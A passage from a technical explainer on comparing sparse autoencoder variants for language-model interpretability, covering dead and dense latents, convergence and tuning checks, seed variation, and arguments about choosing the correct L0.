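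For the March 2025 release, Karvonen and colleagues retrained their ReLU SAEs with a newer recipe from Anthropic. The result reversed, and the ReLU SAEs now had the most absorption of all the variants. After inspecting the old SAEs, the team concluded that a high percentage of dead latents had probably caused the low absorption scores. This fits their earlier finding that absorption got worse as SAEs got wider in all the variants they tested in 2024. An SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrower, so it has fewer specific latents that could absorb a general one. But the team changed other training settings in the same release, so the reversal does not isolate the effect of dead latents.

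Dead latents had the opposite effect on Matryoshka SAEs in SynthSAEBench. These SAEs recovered the benchmark's known features best overall, but their scores fell at low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the number of dead latents rose sharply at an L0 of 15, even with the standard AuxK loss, and they attribute the lower scores to these dead latents rather than to a basic flaw in Matryoshka SAEs.

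The standard loss suits Matryoshka SAEs poorly because it trains all dead latents on the error of the full SAE. The smallest nested dictionary, the first 128 latents, leaves a much larger error. A dead latent among them would therefore learn to fix the wrong error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replaced the standard loss with a separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m\,\big\|(x - \hat{x}_m) - \hat{e}_m\big\|_2^2,$$

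where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\hat{e}_m$ is the prediction of its error by the dead latents that this dictionary adds to the previous one. The factor $s_m$ reduces the loss when few of those latents are dead. The new loss left fewer latents dead and improved feature recovery, most of all at low L0. This supports their explanation, although the loss might also help in ways that have nothing to do with dead latents.

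Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to be counted as alive. In a language model, such a latent might represent a very rare concept. But in SynthSAEBench, the rarest features are set to fire about once in 2,000 samples, so a good latent for one of them would fire about 500 times in a million samples. A latent that fires only a handful of times in that many samples is almost certainly not tracking any feature correctly.

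### How many dead latents are too many?

There is no agreed limit on the share of dead latents in a fair comparison. How many are too many depends on the size of the claimed lead. By the GPT-4 formula, 7% dead latents in the baseline could explain most of a 1% lead for a new variant but almost none of a 30% lead. If 40% of the baseline's latents were dead, even a 5% lead would be doubtful. When both SAEs have similar shares of dead latents, the effects should partly cancel out.

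When two SAEs have very different shares of dead latents, the best response is to retrain the one with more, using a suitable remedy, and see whether the gap in error remains. If that takes too much compute, the control can be an SAE with few dead latents and as many working latents as the affected SAE. For example, if the baseline has 9,830 working latents and the new variant still has a lower error when trained with only 9,830 latents in total, the number of dead latents alone can't explain its lead. Some variants keep losing latents even after careful tuning. This is a real weakness, and readers should see the death rates of these variants alongside their results.

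Dead latents can distort tests of individual concepts more than tests of average error. If 7% of the latents are dead, the predicted reconstruction error barely changes, but those latents might have represented rare concepts that a researcher wanted to find. Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with and without the auxiliary loss, then tested whether different meanings of a word activated different latents. The SAE trained with the loss had far fewer dead latents and better accuracy, precision and recall. They compared the SAEs under only one set of training settings, so the size of the improvement may differ under others.

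A high death rate is much stronger evidence of a problem than a low one is of good features. Latents that fire on nearly every token or duplicate one another still count as alive. A JumpReLU SAE can also avoid dead latents by activating too many latents at once. When Simon and colleagues trained mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, none of the latents were dead, but L0 was above 640 instead of the intended 64.

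An SAE with fewer dead latents can still be worse at recovering features. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso never found a dead latent in a Matching Pursuit SAE, and these SAEs also had the lowest reconstruction error. Yet they matched the known features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs, which had the most trouble with dead latents, matched them best. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that normalising each activation reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the one without normalisation.

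## Which other checks show that both models trained properly?

A low death rate shows only that most latents fire. An SAE with no dead latents may still have stopped training too early, trained at the wrong learning rate or learned the same direction with many latents. Each of these faults changes the error at a given L0 and can therefore create or hide an advantage for one variant. Most of the checks need only the training logs and a pass over held-out text, but measuring the effect of the random seed takes extra training runs.

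### Convergence

The basic plot is held-out error against training tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. In a healthy run, the curve has flattened by the end. A sensible test of flatness is whether the error's recent fall is small compared with the claimed lead. If the baseline's error fell by 3% over the last doubling of tokens and the new variant leads by 2%, more training might close the gap. Stopping early favours whichever SAE learns faster. A curve can also flatten because the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, so the plot should mark where any decay begins.

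The SAE that converges more slowly is often the wider one. Tokens to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, as described earlier, and Gao and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.65 on GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.6, an SAE eight times as wide needs about 3.5 times as many tokens. A baseline given 50% more latents to balance compute, like the ReLU SAEs in the Gated comparison, needs about 28% more tokens. Limited compute can prevent full convergence, as it did for OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

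When a variant uses a sparsity penalty, its L0 should be plotted over the course of training, because it can drift throughout. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU SAEs with the same penalty strength on 5 million and on 500 million activations. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, L0 was 181 after the short run and 220 after the long one. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, it was 269 after the short run and 241 after the long one. SAEs matched on L0 early in training may therefore not stay matched as training continues.

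To find out how much data an SAE needs, Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations and compared each smaller run with the largest. They matched latents one-to-one between the two runs, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table gives their results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. The loss-recovered figures are for 16,384 latents and $k = 80$.

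| Training activations | Loss recovered | Latents shared with the 500-million run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 97.9% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 98.5% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 98.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 98.7% | – |

Loss recovered levels off early, while the latents are still changing, but it makes differences between runs look small. The 5-million run leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered and the 500-million run leaves 1.3%, so the shorter run adds about 60% more loss to the language model than the longer one does. The 50-million run adds roughly 15% more than the 500-million run, which is enough to decide many comparisons between variants. A plateau in loss recovered is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

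Ghosh and colleagues write that they used the same number of optimisation steps at every budget and used each activation only once. These cannot both be true at their fixed batch size of 2,048, so the smaller runs may have had fewer updates as well as less data. They also do not compare two full 500-million runs with each other, so there is no baseline for judging the low share of matching latents. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, runs with different starting weights would probably share even fewer latents.

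Undertraining can also make an SAE look better than it is. In the ReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, feature absorption was lower after 5 million activations than after 500 million, by an average of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dead latents had a similar effect on the early SAEBench results.

Both models should also be trained on the same number and kind of activations. Ghosh and colleagues selected training activations that were far from those already selected, and this sample contained more activations with large norms than a random sample did. The BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations selected this way recovered 95.1% of the loss, compared with 97.9% for random sampling. The first SAE also fired only 51 latents per token at inference, although $k$ was 80.

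### Tuning each variant

A learning rate that suits one variant may be too high or too low for another, so each variant should be trained at several learning rates, with a sparsity–reconstruction curve drawn for each rate. Comparing whole curves matters for variants with a sparsity penalty, because changing the learning rate also changes their L0. The sweep should include rates above and below the best one that give worse results, because otherwise a better rate may lie outside the tested range. A baseline trained only at the new variant's settings will usually have a higher error than necessary, which exaggerates the new variant's advantage.

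Gao and colleagues ran separate sweeps for their baselines on GPT-2 small. They tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths for ReLU, three and five for Gated, and three and six for ProLU. They also tried two approximate gradients for ProLU. The sweep showed, as a single training run could not have, that with one of these gradients L0 stayed below 25 however weak the penalty, so that version could not be compared at an L0 of 128.

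A learning rate chosen on a short pilot run may be much too high for a long one. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence was about four times lower than the rate that gave the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. The best rate also depends on the SAE's width, $n$. The largest rate that worked fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an SAE eight times as wide needs a maximum rate about 2.8 times lower.

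Other parts of the training setup can matter as much as the learning rate. In TopK SAEs, initializing each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction substantially lowered the squared error, and keeping decoder directions at length one lowered it slightly. Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights, which let them use slightly higher learning rates. A researcher who adds such improvements only to the new variant measures their effect together with the firing rule's.

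### Firing frequencies and dense latents

A firing-frequency histogram shows how an SAE spreads its activity over its latents. For each latent $i$, the researcher measures $p_i$, the share of tokens on which it fires, and then plots the number of latents at each value of $\log_{10} p_i$. The frequencies add up to L0:

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Two SAEs with the same width and L0 therefore have the same average frequency, but the histogram can show how differently they spread it.

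A healthy histogram usually has one broad hump that covers several powers of ten. A second hump at the far left means that many latents almost never fire. These latents count as alive but contribute little, so they reduce the effective width much as dead latents do. Bricken and colleagues saw more than one hump in their SAEs. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and saw only one.

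The right-hand end contains the *dense latents*, commonly defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A few of them can account for much of L0. Suppose an SAE has an L0 of 32 and 20 latents that each fire on half of all tokens. These 20 contribute 10 to L0, which leaves 22 for the other 16,364 latents. In a second SAE with the same L0 but no dense latents, all 32 come from sparse latents. The first SAE could have the lower error because its dense latents reconstruct a few directions with high variance, but this improvement would not come from the sparse latents that researchers usually hope to interpret. It is therefore useful to report both the number of dense latents and the sum of $p_i$ over them.

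The 10% threshold should be compared with the average firing rate. In an SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so most latents may be dense however well the SAE was trained.

Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are faults. Some suspected that they were a by-product of training because they are hard to interpret from the text they fire on. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by a trained TopK SAE's dense latents from the activations, and a new SAE trained on the remainder had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still had many dense latents. The result held for 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the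 number of dense latents.

Some dense latents also have identifiable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or the whole text, which is information a language model may need at every token. Others lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. In an SAE for layer 25 from the public Gemma Scope collection, only 0.4% of latents were clearly aligned with these directions, but those latents included 40% of the dense ones. Removing one of these dense latents from the activations noticeably changed how spread out the model's predictions were. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the scale factor in the model's final normalisation, so the model seems to use this latent's direction to adjust its confidence.

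These experiments make it likely that dense latents come from signals in the activations, but they do not show that each dense latent is a separate feature. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a single quantity in the language model that can be positive or negative, such as a position relative to some midpoint. A comparison can be fair even if both SAEs have dense latents, but a large difference in how many they have calls for an explanation.

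### Near-duplicate latents

Two latents with almost the same decoder direction give an SAE little more than one of them would. To find such pairs, the researcher computes, for each latent, its highest cosine with any other latent's decoder direction:

$$c_i = \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

A histogram of $c_i$ shows how many latents have a close copy. For comparison, cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, so among 16,384 random directions the closest neighbour typically has a cosine of about 0.14. A cut-off of 0.9 for close copies is far above that. Related features may well have cosines between 0.14 and 0.9, so moderate overlap is not evidence of a fault.

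A count of near-identical latents should use the signed cosine, because opposite pairs have cosines near −1 and a count based on absolute values would wrongly include them. Sun and colleagues looked for opposite pairs by multiplying the cosine of the two encoder rows by the cosine of the two decoder directions. That product is close to 1 both when the latents are opposites and when they are nearly identical. They checked for nearly identical pairs and report seeing none, but this covers only the SAEs they studied.

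Duplicates that fire on different tokens reduce the effective width and leave L0 unchanged. Duplicates that fire together also raise L0 without improving the reconstruction. For example, if an activation contains a direction with strength 3, one latent can supply it with a value of 3, or two identical latents can supply it with values of 1.5 each, which adds 2 to L0 instead of 1. An L1 penalty does not discourage this, because the values sum to 3 either way. JumpReLU's L0 penalty counts both latents, and in a TopK SAE the extra latent takes one of the $k$ places. Both kinds of duplicate make the SAE that has more of them look worse at a given L0. Comparing encoder rows as well, or counting how often the two latents fire on the same token, shows which kind is present.

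### Variation between seeds

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights and sometimes the order of its training data. Training the same SAE with several seeds shows how much of one SAE's lead over another could be luck. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained eight TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$ at each of two layers of Pythia-70M. Six runs had different starting weights and data orders, and the other two shared their starting weights but had different data orders. Li then measured unexplained variance on about a million activations drawn after training. At layer 3, the best of the eight runs left 0.1128 unexplained and the worst left 0.1131. At layer 4, the best left 0.1543 and the worst 0.1559.

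The best and worst of the eight runs differ by about 0.3% of the error at layer 3 and 1% at layer 4. The range of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 2.85 standard deviations, so the standard deviation at layer 4 is about 0.36% of the error for one run and about 0.5% for the difference between two runs. A 1% lead at layer 4 based on one run per variant would be weak evidence, while seed noise could not plausibly explain a 5% lead. All eight runs used the same text, learning rate and firing rule, on a very small language model. Variants whose L0 also changes from run to run may vary more.

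The latents vary far more than the error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. By the rule for shared latents that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted, the two SAEs had 42% of their latents in common. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

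Latents found in more SAEs tended to have more accurate automatic explanations, but some found in only one SAE also had accurate ones, so the unmatched latents are not all noise. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

The share of latents that match depends on the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines fell into two groups, high and low, so a cut-off between them is reasonable. The groups may be less distinct in SAEs with less training. For a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B trained on 50 million activations, Ghosh and colleagues counted 73% of latents as shared at a cut-off of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Another common measure averages each latent's highest cosine with any latent in the other SAE. Many latents can match the same one, so duplicates can raise the score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with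 Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute cosines in this measure, so a latent can also match one that points in the opposite direction.

The overlap in latents between seeds rises with training time and falls as the width or $k$ increases, so comparing this overlap across two variants is not very informative unless all three match. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did. ReLU SAEs still shared more than TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. ReLU SAEs usually reconstruct worst at a given L0, so a better sparsity-reconstruction curve does not imply more reproducible latents.

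The earlier example, $x = 3u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3$, shows how the error can stay the same while the latents change. Consider a second dictionary with the directions

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1 + 2u_2 - u_3), \quad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1 - u_2 + 2u_3), \quad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-u_1 + 2u_2 + 2u_3).$$

These are also perpendicular and of length one, and $x$ equals $3v_1 + 2v_2 + v_3$. Both dictionaries therefore leave 5/14 of the activation unexplained with one latent, 1/14 with two and nothing with three. Yet no cosine between a $u$ and a $v$ is above 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries share no latents. Their errors would not be equal on every activation, but the error on this one gives no reason to prefer either dictionary.

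Something similar seems to happen in trained SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that change between seeds each contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, but together span subspaces that recur between seeds. Li tried to rebuild each decoder direction in one SAE from those in another with a different seed. A single direction was enough for only 20% of them, and the rest needed a combination of directions or could not be rebuilt well. More data would not necessarily resolve this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge to the same latents as the training data grows, but their proof assumes, among other conditions, that the loss has only one best set of directions.

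### The checks together

Passing these checks shows that an SAE was trained properly, but its latents may still not be the language model's own features. Two well-trained SAEs can have nearly the same reconstruction error and share fewer than half of their latents.

| Check | What to plot or compute | Healthy result | Effect of a failure on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Held-out error and L0 against training tokens | Both flat, with recent changes in error much smaller than the lead | Favours the faster learner, often the narrower SAE |
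| Tuning | A sparsity–reconstruction curve for each learning rate | Best rate inside the tested range for both variants | Favours the variant with more tuning, usually the new one |
| Firing frequencies | Histogram of $\log_{10} p_i$, and the part of L0 due to dense latents | One broad hump, with similar dense shares in both SAEs | Dense latents may lower error without better sparse latents; very rare ones reduce effective width |
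| Near-duplicates | Each latent's highest signed decoder cosine | Few above 0.9 | Makes the SAE with more duplicates look worse |
| Error between seeds | Error at matched L0 over several runs | Spread much smaller than the lead | Can favour either variant by luck |
| Latents between seeds | Share with a close match in another run | No agreed standard | Little effect on error, but weakens claims about individual latents |

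## Is there a correct L0, and what happens below it?

The comparisons so far treat L0 as a free choice, as long as both SAEs use the same value. That is reasonable if a language model's activations have no definite number of features per token. If they do have one, an SAE with a lower L0 can't represent all the features present, and training may compensate by changing the directions the SAE learns.

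Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs at many penalty strengths and plotted unexplained variance against the number of active latents. The curves were smooth, with no visible bend. If every activation were a sum of about 50 features, one might expect a bend at 50 active latents, with the error falling quickly before that point and slowly after it. The researchers considered the smooth curves "some evidence" against a single correct decomposition, but added that confirming this would take many more experiments.

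*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) argues that an SAE has a correct L0 and that training it at a different L0 makes it learn the wrong features.

### Toy models with known features

Their argument starts from synthetic activations. They choose the feature directions and how often each feature fires, so they know the average number of features active per sample, which they call the *true L0*.

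The smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature fires on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Another, trained at an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution but moved away from it. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another.

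When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlation to −0.4, the same latents gained a negative component of feature 0, and with no correlation they gained none. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Negative mixing could be especially common in language, where most subjects rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", which would make no sense to someone interpreting the latent's direction.

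The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents again learned every feature when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features, limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared its squared error with that of the trained SAE. An earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a similar test with 20 features, one of which is positively correlated with each of the other 19.

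| Toy model | True L0 | L0 in the test | Error with the correct dictionary | Error of the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features | about 5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 50 features | 11 | 5 | 4.88 | 2.73 |

The trained SAE had 21% less error in the first test and 44% less in the second. In the 50-feature model, it had less error than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents had almost no relation to the true features. A researcher whose method recovered a model's features perfectly would therefore conclude from a comparison at a matched L0 of 5 that the method had failed.

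### Why mixing pays

A case with two features shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose feature $f_1$ fires alone on 40% of tokens, $f_1$ and $f_2$ fire together on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when it fires, and their directions are perpendicular. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use at most one latent per token.

With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly when it fires alone. When both fire, it can supply only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4. Now suppose the first latent points along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$, scaled to length one. The error on $f_1$ alone rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on the pair falls from 1 to 0.077, so the average drops to

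$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154.$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this example to prove their first theorem, that the correct dictionary does not minimise the error for two features and one active latent if the features ever fire together. The proof keeps the second latent fixed at $f_2$, so it does not find the best dictionary. In this example, a better dictionary keeps $f_1$ and replaces $f_2$ with the direction of $f_1 + f_2$. One active latent then reconstructs each token exactly, but no latent represents $f_2$.

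Their second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features in a TopK SAE with no offsets and with the same directions in its encoder and decoder. It says that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than $k$ active features. The proof tilts one latent slightly towards another feature:

$$d_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

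On tokens where both features are active but only latent $i$ fires, the tilted latent supplies some of the missing feature. On all other tokens, the tilt adds only an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The slope of the average error at $\varepsilon = 0$ is therefore

$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that both features are active but only latent $i$ fires, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are their strengths. With strengths of 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by about 0.2 on a token of type $A$. It rises by about 0.02 on a token where both latents fire, and by 0.01 where $f_i$ is active without $f_j$. The tilt can pay even if tokens of type $A$ are fairly uncommon.

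The theorem only partly matches the experiments. It always predicts positive mixing because feature strengths are positive, but the trained SAEs mixed features negatively when they were anti-correlated and did not mix them when they were uncorrelated. A likely reason is that the theorem leaves out the learned offset. The offset can supply each feature's average contribution, so mixing a second feature into a latent helps only if the latent's own feature predicts whether the second is above or below its average.

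The theorem also applies to some SAEs with the correct average L0. In the 50-feature model, many samples have more than 11 active features, so a TopK SAE with $k = 11$ would leave some out. BatchTopK mostly avoids this by using more latents for those samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately, but expect their results to apply to it. At the same L0, TopK may mix features more than BatchTopK.

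### What happens above the true L0

An SAE whose L0 is too high also learns wrong features, but for a different reason. It has more latents per token than it needs, so many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the loss does not favour the correct one. In the 20-feature model with a true L0 of 5, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports slightly damaged latents at an L0 of 6 and mostly broken ones at 8. Unlike at low L0, the latents did not consistently absorb the feature that correlated with all the others. The damage was worst for the rarest features, rather than for the most common ones as it was below the true L0.

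Training also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually to 11 over 25,000 training steps and held it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. Mixed latents had lowered the second SAE's reconstruction error while L0 was small, and it seems to have stayed in a local minimum. Starting with a dense code and making it sparser should therefore be safer than the reverse.

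The forum post also describes an SAE trained on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. With enough weight on the high-L0 error, the SAE recovered every feature, even though neither L0 was correct. This might reduce the need to know the true L0, but the published test covers only the 20-feature model.

### Finding the correct L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions should overlap more. The *decoder pairwise cosine similarity* is the average overlap over all pairs of latents:

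$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

An average over all pairs of latents differs from the previous section's near-duplicate check, which records only each latent's closest neighbour. A few hundred duplicated latents would barely change the average, but a small component shared by every latent could raise it noticeably.

Suppose the features are perpendicular and each latent also contains a shared direction with weight $\gamma$. The cosine between any two latents is then $\gamma^2$, so a weight of 0.3 would give 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. A weight of 0.1 would raise that average only to about 0.019, so the metric detects heavy mixing much better than light mixing.

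In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the same L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped.

The language-model tests used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat range. Both models had a bend at an L0 of around 200, where the sharp rise began, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the elbow.

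They compared this with sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as a text's language, from the values of a few latents. Performance on more than 100 such tasks also peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. The agreement matters because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels and sparse probing does not depend directly on the angles between latents.

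They trained further SAEs on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. With 16 latents per probe, F1 scores ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 for SAEs with L0s between 10 and about 3,000. Scores were clearly lower at very low L0, but those SAEs were still usable for many of the tasks. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found that several measures from SAEBench, a different benchmark, were noisier than researchers had assumed. The exact position of a shallow peak in probing scores therefore deserves less weight than the drop at very low L0.

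### Can training find L0 by itself?

In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs ended with an L0 close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit Anthropic's training recipe, which they used for these SAEs. The toy data probably helped too, because active features had strengths near 1 and inactive ones had strength 0, so many different thresholds would separate them equally well. In a language model, features may have strengths down to zero, and a small change in the threshold could change how many fire.

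At high L0 on Gemma-2-2b, JumpReLU SAEs had a lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ than BatchTopK SAEs and did much better at sparse probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds let each latent stay closer to its own best firing rate. But this does not mean that JumpReLU will find the right L0 regardless of the penalty.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that its learned-threshold SAEs failed to stay sparse on Qwen3-8B. Their L0 started at about 80 and rose within a few hundred steps. It ended in the thousands at widths of both 16,384 and 65,536, across penalty strengths that differed by a factor of more than 30. These runs used only 50 million tokens, so longer training or a different recipe might have given another result.

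Other automatic methods can also set a high L0. Top-AFA adds latents for each token until their combined size is close to that of the activation. *ClasSAE* (2026) reports an L0 of about 1,184 for Top-AFA, while most of the other SAEs in the comparison were near their target of 380. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, but JumpReLU explained 98.6% with about a third as many active latents. We can't tell from these figures which L0 was closer to correct, because the true features are unknown.

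Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$ during training. Their controller starts with a high L0 and lowers it slowly, because a brief period below the correct value could damage the latents permanently. The controller worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. For now, their method requires training a series of SAEs at different L0s.

### How far the argument reaches

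The toy models assume that every activation is a sum of separate linear features, but some concepts may not fit this description. Days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle in activation space, and it is unclear whether a point on that circle counts as one active feature or two. If a language model represents many concepts this way, it may have no single true L0, although very sparse SAEs could still mix features.

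An SAE with all 50 correct features in the toy model should have almost no error once its L0 reaches 11, so its error curve should flatten sharply at that point. The real curves that Cunningham and colleagues found are smooth and keep falling gradually. This makes a sharply defined correct L0 less plausible for language models, but it doesn't rule out mixing at an L0 of 20. Noise, weak features and an SAE too narrow to represent every feature could all hide a bend.

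The metric also assumes that the correct directions are nearly perpendicular. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that strong correlations in language-model activations lead SAEs to learn directions with high cosine similarity to one another. Some of that overlap may be real, since the features for two related animals could share a component. Minimising $c_{\text{dec}}$ would then penalise an SAE for representing them accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the metric mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, because its minimum can be broad.

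One L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, and changing the average L0 cannot correct both problems at once. To look for this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b onto the decoder directions of SAEs with different L0s. If the decoder directions mix features very little, most projections should be close to zero. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections were widely spread. At 750, the central peak was even narrower than at 200, but a second group of large projections had appeared. They think that some latents had improved between 200 and 750 while others had begun to mix features.

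The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In one experiment on the 50-feature model, the SAE had only 25 latents. The best such SAE should represent the 25 most common features, which have a true L0 of 7.6 rather than 11. The latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, but even there they contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. Researchers usually assume that language models have far more features than any SAE has latents. The L0 of 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for Gemma-2-2b is therefore an estimate only for SAEs with 32,768 latents, and wider SAEs may need a higher L0.

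The Gated SAE experiments are harder to reconcile with the toy models. In the experiments, decoders trained at an L0 of around 100 beat those trained at a lower L0, even when using only ten latents. In the toy models, the sparser training would have produced the better dictionary for that test. Very sparse training on a language model may also harm the decoder in other ways, for example by giving many latents too few tokens to learn from.

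Even an SAE with the right L0 may not learn the right features. Chanin et al. found in *A Is for Absorption* (2024) that changing an SAE's width or sparsity was not enough to remove feature absorption. On the larger synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that no SAE fully recovered the known features at any L0 they tried.

### Minimum description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a way to choose L0 that does not require a true L0. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, who needs both the decoder and the active latents for each token. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough tokens the latents make up nearly all of the message. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its value and say which latent it is. With $B$ bits for a value and $n$ latents to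 choose from, the length of the message for one token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n).$$

Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the paper recommends the one with the shortest message. A GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376. By the same formula, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would need about 2,006 bits. The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the bits for the latent's value by the bits for its index instead of adding them. With the 2,006-bit figure, the GPT-2 SAE still has the shortest message, but by a smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance.

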